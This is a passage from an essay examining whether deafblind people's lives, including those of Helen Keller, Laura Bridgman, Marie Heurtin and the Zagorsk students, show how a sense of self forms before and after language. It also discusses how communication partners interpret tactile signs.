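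The order of these steps makes sense given the sticker studies, if Smith is right that people are easier to match with people than with dolls. It also helps with the problem that dolls don't feel much like people to a blind child, because the child learns what the doll is a model of before getting to the doll. The steps also give the child what Lacan's infant got from the mirror, a complete body outside the child's own, with the advantage that this body responds.

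The evidence that it works comes mainly from teachers' descriptions of individual children. Many of the children had some useful sight or hearing, and their teachers used the whole programme for years, so it is impossible to say what the body-matching contributed. A child who copies a wire figure's raised arm does so while holding the figure. Like passing the mirror test, this shows that the child can connect an outside body with its own when prompted.

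Van Dijk's later steps come closer to a self-concept. The child begins to repeat a movement after the partner has stopped, and then to use part of an activity to ask for the whole. A girl who has often gone on the swing with her teacher may stand in the corridor, away from the swing, and rock back and forth. If she then takes her teacher's hand and heads for the playground, her rocking body stands for what she did there and wants to do again.

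## What do deafblind people's lives show about the self before and after language?

A girl who rocks to ask for the swing can't tell anyone what her life was like before she could ask. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and had almost no words until she was nearly seven. She later gave conflicting accounts of the years in between in two books.

In *The World I Live In* (1908), Helen Keller writes that before her teacher came, "I did not know that I am." She felt anger, satisfaction and desire, but she had neither will nor intellect and went from one thing to the next on blind impulse. She had the sense of touch, but she still didn't know that she lived, acted or wanted anything. She writes that she began to think when she learned the meaning of "I" and "me" and "found that I was something".

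If Keller was right, her life is the most direct evidence that first-person thought requires language. George Herbert Mead told his students that, as Keller herself had recognised, she had no self until she could communicate through symbols. But he was relying on her account, so his remark adds no evidence for it.

### Pranks, plans and a hidden key

Five years earlier, in *The Story of My Life* (1903), Keller had described the same period quite differently. She recalls nodding for "yes", pulling for "come" and pushing for "go". To ask for ice cream, she pretended to turn the handle of the freezer and shivered. At five she folded the clean laundry and could tell her own clothes from other people's. After she learned what a key does, she locked her mother in the pantry for three hours and sat on the porch steps, laughing as she felt the pounding on the door. When her teacher, Anne Sullivan,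 arrived in March 1887, Keller soon locked her in too and hid the key under a wardrobe. Her father had to get Sullivan out through the window with a ladder.

In one memory that concerns the self more directly, Keller says that before Sullivan came she had noticed that other people talked with their mouths instead of using signs, and so she knew she was different from them. Sometimes she stood between two people who were talking and touched their lips. She moved her own lips too, and when nothing happened she kicked and screamed until she was exhausted. If the memory is accurate, she was comparing herself with other people and had found something they could do that she couldn't.

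In 1908 Keller still accepted that she had done many of these things, but denied that any thought lay behind them. She wrote that she had folded the clothes from an "instinct of aping others", and had shut the window when it rained because she associated the smell of rain with getting wet. That may well explain the laundry and the window, but not what she did with the doll that her aunt made out of towels on a train journey, which Keller includes in the same list. The doll had no face, and the missing eyes bothered Keller more than anything else about it. Nobody else had thought of adding eyes, so she wasn't copying anyone when she found her aunt's cape, pulled off two beads and showed that she wanted them sewn on. Her aunt lifted the child's hand to her own eyes to check, and Keller nodded hard.

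Keller's positive evidence that she did not think is also weak. She says she remembers, by touch, that she never contracted her forehead as people do when they think. But people can think without frowning. She may also have got this test from Sullivan, who taught her the word "think" by touching her forehead while she puzzled over a string of beads.

Keller's two books are easier to reconcile if the later one is mainly about knowledge of her own mind. In it she writes that she did not know *that* she knew, acted or desired, which is the kind of thought that Baker's sentences with two "I"s express. A child could plan a prank, remember where the key was and want her mother back without having any concept of a plan, a memory or a want. On this reading, the 1908 claim is believable and fits most of what Keller had written in 1903. Her further claim that she had no will is much harder to accept,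 especially since her family could rarely stop her doing what she wanted.

### What Anne Sullivan wrote down in 1887

Sullivan wrote letters about her pupil within days of the events, and Keller's autobiography includes many of them. Sullivan was only one observer and badly wanted to succeed, but she also reported her failures, and she couldn't have known what Keller would say about these months twenty years later.

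On the day they met, Keller searched Sullivan's bag, probably for sweets. Sullivan pointed to a trunk in the hall and to herself and nodded, to show that she had a trunk. Then she made Keller's sign for eating. Keller understood at once, ran downstairs and told her mother, in signs, that there was candy for her in a trunk. Nobody had yet taught Keller a word, but she had understood her own sign when someone else used it, and had passed on news about something neither she nor her mother could touch. Her sign for eating seems to have come close to meeting Mead's condition for a meaningful gesture before she had any of the symbols he thought she needed.

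Within the first few days, Sullivan also noticed that whenever anyone gave Keller something, she pointed to it, then to herself, and nodded. Sullivan took this to be her sign for possession. Deaf infants point at themselves too, well before they master pronouns. But Keller was also connecting her body with an object, as a child does when saying "mine".

By 20 March, Keller could spell a few words but did not understand that they were names. She crocheted a chain long enough to reach across the room, then patted herself on the arm. Perhaps she was only repeating the pats she got from other people, but she was still treating herself as they treated her when they were pleased.

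On 5 April, Keller understood that things have names when Sullivan pumped water over one of her hands and spelled "water" into the other. She came to "I" gradually after that.

| 1887 | How Keller referred to herself |
|---|---|
| Early March | Points to a gift, then to herself, and nods |
| June | "Give Helen drink water" |
| 3 July | "I am good to-morrow. Helen is good all days." |
| 4 September | "I did tell baby, no, no" |
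| 18 September | "My think is white" |
| 25 October | Uses pronouns "of her own accord", according to Sullivan |

Keller also refers to herself by name in her earliest letters, which open her *Letters (1887–1901)*. In June 1887 she wrote to a cousin that "george will give helen apple", and in July she told her mother that Helen would write her a letter.

In the July sentence in the table, Helen calls herself both "I" and "Helen". She was promising to behave after attacking her nurse, Viney, that day. She made the September remark about her "think" after asking what colour thoughts were. In the same sentence she said that Viney's was black, apparently matching each person's thoughts to their skin. She was attributing one thought to herself and another to someone else more than a month before Sullivan considered her pronouns reliable.

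On 25 October, Sullivan said to Keller, "Helen will go upstairs." Keller laughed and replied, "Teacher is wrong. You will go upstairs." Taken literally, Keller was saying that Sullivan would go upstairs. Sullivan evidently thought Keller was correcting her wording, since someone talking to Helen should call her "you". If so, Keller had worked out which word was right from Sullivan's position rather than her own, which is what children find hard about pronouns. A stranger might have recorded the same words as a pronoun reversal. Keller's laugh makes a mistake less likely, but the example shows how much the interpretation of even a clear sentence depends on the listener.

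When spelling to Keller, Sullivan had often called her "Helen" and herself "Teacher", which may be why Keller was slow to use "I". Keller had begun to reason before she used the word. In April she wanted to give her baby sister candy, but her mother told her the baby couldn't eat it. Keller felt inside the baby's mouth, pointed to her own teeth, got the word for them, and spelled that the baby had no teeth and so couldn't eat. She had used her own body to understand her sister's six months before she began using the pronouns that she later believed had made her think.

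Keller had been pretending with dolls for even longer. On 11 March, Sullivan saw her feed milk to her doll Nancy, slap its back as if the doll were choking, and then pat it gently. Unlike Fraiberg and Adelson's Kathie, Keller pretended with dolls at least seven months before she mastered "I". But she had seen people and knew what a doll was supposed to look like.

### Nineteen months of sight and hearing

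Keller's early sight and hearing make her a poor test of how a self-concept forms. She walked on her first birthday, copied whatever she saw people do, and could say "How d'ye" and "tea". She kept one word through her illness, "water", which she pronounced "wah-wah" until she learned to spell it. Many children already pass the mirror test at the age when she fell ill, so she may have had a simple self-concept by then. If she did, her pointing to herself at six shows only that the concept survived, or that it was easier to rebuild than to form for the first time.

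Keller had no language before 1887, but like Ildefonso's friends, she could still communicate. Her mother understood many of her signs and could make herself understood. So could Martha Washington, the cook's daughter, who knew that two cupped hands on the ground meant eggs in the long grass.

Keller's memories raise a different problem, because she wrote them down after years of reading. When she was eleven, she published a story called "The Frost King" that closely resembled one by Margaret Canby. Someone had probably read Canby's story to her three years earlier, but she didn't remember it. Afterwards she was so afraid of repeating the mistake that she checked even letters to her mother. In her autobiography she admits that she can't always tell her own thoughts from those she has read. The 1908 book shows signs of this too. In it she concludes that a person comes into being through free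 choice and rationality, the two faculties that Emanuel Swedenborg, the Swedish mystic whose teachings she followed, considered essential to being human.

Helen Keller did not always give the same date for her awakening. In 1903 she wrote that the word "water" awakened her soul at the pump. Later in the same book she says that she lived "the unconscious life of a little child" until the trouble over "The Frost King" turned her thoughts inward. In 1908 she credited the words "I" and "me". Each of these may have been a real change, since a person can become newly aware of themselves more than once. But because she linked her awakening to three such different events, her memory isn't good evidence that any one of them created the self.

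Even the scene at the pump was less sudden than it seems. Keller recalled that she had been confusing "mug" with "water". Sullivan wrote in her letter that the confusion was between "mug" and "milk", and that Keller had already asked for the name of water that morning while washing. Keller asked for names by pointing at a thing and patting Sullivan's hand, so she had some idea of what she was asking for, though she may not have understood that *everything* has a name.

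Keller acknowledged some of these difficulties. She wrote that what people suppose they thought as children may be quite different from what they experienced, and that she could know what her early years had been like only from the testimony of her parents and friends. They and Sullivan described a child who made plans and demanded things for herself.

### Laura Bridgman and Marie Heurtin

Keller's mother had hope for her daughter because she had read about Laura Bridgman in Charles Dickens's *American Notes*. Bridgman was born in New Hampshire in 1829 and lost her sight, her hearing and most of her smell and taste to scarlet fever at two. So touch played an even larger part in her life than in Keller's, but like Keller she had seen, heard and begun to talk before her illness.

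Samuel Gridley Howe began teaching Laura Bridgman in 1837, when she was seven, at the Boston institution for the blind that later sent Anne Sullivan to teach Helen Keller. He put raised-letter labels on spoons, keys and other familiar objects. She learned to match loose labels to the objects, then to build the words from separate letters, and later to spell them with her fingers. Howe thought that for weeks she had only been imitating and remembering, until she suddenly understood that she could use these signs to show someone else what was in her mind.

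Howe's reports, which Dickens quotes at length, describe Bridgman talking to herself on her fingers when she was alone. If she misspelled a word with her right hand, she struck that hand with her left, as her teacher would have done. If she spelled it correctly, she patted herself on the head. Sometimes she misspelled a word on purpose with one hand, looked mischievous, then slapped that hand with the other. In June 1887, Keller similarly spelled into her own hand when Sullivan refused to talk to her.

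When Laura Bridgman misspelled a word with one hand, she slapped it with the other. One hand played the pupil and the other the teacher, so she took another person's attitude towards herself. This is one of the best illustrations of Mead's theory on record. It combines double touch with conversation, since she both produced and felt the words and the slap, without seeing or hearing. But she had already had some teaching, so it doesn't show that a child could do this without language.

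Dickens also noticed a doll that Bridgman had dressed. Bridgman, who was twelve by then and could talk fluently with her fingers, wore a green ribbon over her eyes and had tied one over the doll's eyes too. The doll's ribbon suggests that the doll stood for a girl like her, though she may just have thought that dolls should wear what girls wear.

Marie Heurtin is a better case for learning how a self-concept forms. She was born in western France in 1885, and Meshcheryakov (1974), in *Awakening to Life*, describes her as deafblind from birth. By the time she was nine, a school for deaf children and one for blind children had both refused to keep her, and a mental hospital had classed her as an idiot. At nearly ten she went to a convent school at Larnay, near Poitiers, where Sister Sainte-Marguerite taught her.

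The nun noticed that Marie was very attached to a pocket knife she had brought from home. When the nun took it away, Marie was furious. The nun then placed one of Marie's hands across the other in the sign for cutting, and gave the knife back when Marie made the sign herself. Marie went on to learn other signs, then fingerspelling and braille. She became skilled at conversation and later helped to teach her younger sister Marthe, who was also deafblind.

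Heurtin's life is good evidence that a person can come to think "I" with little or no experience of sight or hearing. Nobody could test an infant's hearing accurately in the 1880s, so she may have heard a little at first, but there is no sign that she ever heard or saw enough to learn a language that way. Her case is much weaker evidence about the self before language. Her anger shows that she wanted the knife and remembered having it, but not whether she had a thought about herself as the one who wanted it. The people who saw her behave "like a wild animal" were not looking for such a thought.

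### Did teaching at Zagorsk build minds from nothing?

The writers who made Bridgman and Keller famous described their education as an awakening. Dickens wrote of Bridgman as if she were shut inside a marble cell, hoping someone would wake her immortal soul. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov disagreed. According to *The Meshcheryakov Experiment* (Bakhurst and Padden, 1991), he thought that a mind consists largely of activities people share, and that a child has to acquire it by taking part in them, rather than already having a complete mind that lacks only language.

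Meshcheryakov put this into practice at a home for deafblind children that opened in 1963 at Zagorsk, near Moscow. Teaching began with eating, washing and dressing. An adult might stand behind a child, hold the child's hand round a spoon and bring it to the mouth. As soon as the child began to make part of the movement, the adult did less. Eventually the child could eat alone, and a shortened version of the movement could serve as a gesture for food. Finger spelling came afterwards, much as signs did in van Dijk's programme.

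His friend, the philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, made much larger claims about the results. Ilyenkov described the untaught deafblind child as "a human plant" that would die without a sound if nobody fed it, and would not reach for food half a metre away. He reasoned that if such a child could reach university, society had created the child's whole mind, and biology had contributed only a body capable of learning.

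The description is doubtful even as a starting point. A child who can neither see nor hear cannot know that there is food half a metre away unless it has a smell, so failing to reach for it is no evidence of whether the child wants it. Meshcheryakov believed that these children had to be taught even to smile, but the ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt filmed children born deaf and blind who smiled, laughed and cried in the usual situations. Bakhurst and Padden call the untaught state a theoretical construction, because nearly all the children had received some training at home, good or bad. One girl, Lena G., had been carried about so much in her first two years that she seemed unable to regulate her own temperature. Her passivity may have come from how people treated her rather than from what she lacked at birth.

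The best-known evidence for Ilyenkov's claim was that four students from Zagorsk graduated in psychology from Moscow State University in 1977. *Zagorsk Experiment and the Fate of the Scientist* (Sorokin, Darinskaia and colleagues, 2024) gives the ages at which the students lost their sight and hearing.

| Student | Sight | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Yuri Lerner | Lost at 4 | Lost at 7 |
| Natalia Korneeva | First problems at 2½ | Began to lose it by 11 |
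| Sergey Sirotkin | Lost completely at 5 | Impaired from birth |
| Alexander Suvorov | Much worse by 4 | Worse by 9 |

The graduates pointed out that none of them had been deafblind from birth and that all had stored up visual impressions and learned to speak. Bakhurst and Padden say this of only three of the four. The accounts may differ because Sirotkin's hearing was impaired from the start, but he too could see until he was five. All four had passed the age at which most children say "I" before they lost both sight and hearing. Their degrees are evidence of their determination and of what good teaching can preserve and extend, but not of how a mind begins.

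Critics later accused Ilyenkov and his followers of hiding these facts. Sorokin and colleagues reply that Meshcheryakov never concealed his students' histories, and his own book does include them. Meshcheryakov's defence was that the age of loss makes little difference to a teacher, because a child who becomes deafblind in early childhood returns to the same helpless state. But a child can stop speaking and exploring without losing everything they had developed before becoming deafblind. According to Sorokin and colleagues, Meshcheryakov also stressed that losing sight and hearing had not destroyed his four students' minds, which would mean that their teachers didn't start from nothing.

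The younger children at Zagorsk might have made a better test, but one of the four in the first preparatory group of 1969–1970 had some remaining sight. Meshcheryakov records that this child, Valery S., came to the home at nearly four, and that nobody could establish how much he could see. Total deafblindness from birth is extremely rare, so a programme that admitted only children who had it would have had hardly any pupils.

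Ilyenkov's failure doesn't show that deafblind children have complete minds before they interact with others. Keller pointed to herself and claimed things as her own before she had words, but she did so among people who gave her things and understood her. Meshcheryakov may have been right that children acquire much of their self-concept by doing things with others, even though his students couldn't prove it.

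### How a touch becomes a sign

Research on congenital deafblindness concerns people who were born deafblind or became so before they had a language. Even Keller nearly fits this definition. Many of those studied have some sight or hearing, and many have an intellectual disability. Some never learn more than a few conventional signs, so researchers look for meaning in the movements these people already make.

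The Texas School for the Blind and Visually Impaired (TSBVI) teaches that a strong experience leaves a "bodily emotional trace", a memory of what the person felt on their body and the emotion that went with it. A well-known example from Norway involves Ingerid, a young woman with congenital deafblindness, and her communication partner, Gunnar Vege. He let a crab crawl on her arm. Later, when the crab was gone, she touched the place on her arm where it had been.

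At that point her touch may have been no more than a private reminder, or a scratch. It became more than that because Vege had been there and could touch the same place, imitate the crawling with his fingers and add the conventional sign for a crab. If Ingerid then repeated the movement to bring up the crab again, they had a sign for it that neither had planned. The *Tactile Working Memory Scale*, a manual for professionals, describes a similar progression, in which a partner and the deafblind person first work out what an action or gesture means, and the partner later helps the person move on to a tactile sign language. Partners have to notice how tense a hand is, how fast it moves and how hard it presses, because these take the place of facial expression or tone of voice.

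Ingerid's touch on her arm meets part of the test for a self-concept because it refers to something no longer present, but what it refers to is less certain. She may have meant only "crab" and used her arm as a convenient place for the sign, much as ASL signers put "know" at the forehead. Or she may have meant "the crab walked on *me*", in which case her present arm stood for her arm when the crab was on it, and she was placing herself in her own past. It would help to know what she did after something happened to Vege, such as a crab crawling on *his* arm while she followed it with her hand. If she later touched his arm to recall his experience and her own arm to recall hers, she would be keeping track of whose experience was whose.

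People with congenital deafblindness also make movements that seem to be for themselves. *Sign Construction Based on Heightened Tactile Perception by Persons with Congenital Deafblindness* analyses one video each of two people who combine exploring with expressions addressed to themselves. It describes these expressions by handshape, movement and location, as linguists describe signs, and concludes that they support a new category of sign based on a refined sense of touch.

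If these movements help people to think, they resemble Keller's spelling into her own hand and Bridgman's slapped fingers, except that they don't belong to a language anyone else shares. That would be important evidence that an inner conversation can begin in touch, but two videos can show only that such movements occur and have a structure. A person who feels an object and then strokes their own palm in the same way may be thinking about how it felt, or may want to feel it again. Keller's spelling was easier to interpret because Sullivan could read the words.

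### How much does the partner supply?

All communication needs some interpretation. Nordic Welfare Centre's *Language and Congenital Deafblindness* (2017) gives the example of a small boy who points to a spot on a table with newspapers and pens on it and asks his grandfather what it is. "This is a newspaper," the grandfather says. The boy waits a moment and replies, "It is a table." He knew what he had meant and had the words to say so. A person with congenital deafblindness who gets the wrong answer may only be able to repeat the gesture, turn away or accept the answer.

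The partner therefore has to guess, offer a meaning and watch how the child responds. *The Washing-Smooth Hole-Fish* (Larsen, 2003) analyses conversations with congenitally deafblind children by looking at the range of meanings an expression could have and how the two people negotiate between them. Suppose a boy rubs his cheek after a trip to the beach. He might mean the wind, the towel or his father's beard. If his teacher blows on his cheek and he laughs and rubs it again, the wind becomes more likely. If she brings a towel and he pushes it away, the wind becomes more likely still. But he might also laugh because he likes being blown on, and rubbing his cheek would then come to mean "wind" even if it had not before.

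Statped's *Communicative relations*, from the Norwegian special education service, describes such meanings as co-authored. This is a sensible approach to teaching, since adults treat hearing babies' babbling as conversation long before it is one, and that probably helps the babies learn. But a co-authored meaning doesn't show what the boy thought before the teacher answered, because the two of them may have jointly produced a thought about him that he didn't already have.

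Larger studies don't automatically solve this problem. *Interaction and Bodily Emotional Traces* (Bloeming-Wolbrink, 2018) examined a two-stage training programme for five adults with congenital deafblindness and an intellectual disability, and ten of their caregivers. The programme aimed to improve their interaction, and to help the adults use expressions based on bodily traces and the caregivers recognise them. Training started at different times for different participants (a multiple-baseline design), so if each person's behaviour changed only once their training began, the training was probably responsible. But a rise in recognised expressions could still mean either that the adults were expressing more or that their caregivers were noticing more.

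Facilitated communication, another method that relies on touch, is a cautionary case. A helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while that person types. When researchers in the 1990s showed the helper and the typist different pictures, the typed answers matched what the helper had seen. The helpers had been writing the messages without realising it. Partners of people with congenital deafblindness usually claim much less, and they don't treat a touch on the arm as a complete sentence.

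They could still take the same precaution. After an event such as the one with the crab, a second partner who knew the person well but was unaware of what had happened could spend time with them and write down what the person seemed to be recalling. If the second partner wrote that something had crawled along the person's arm, the meaning could not have come from the first partner's memory. A failure to understand would be harder to interpret, because a sign that began as a shared experience may make sense only to someone who shared it.
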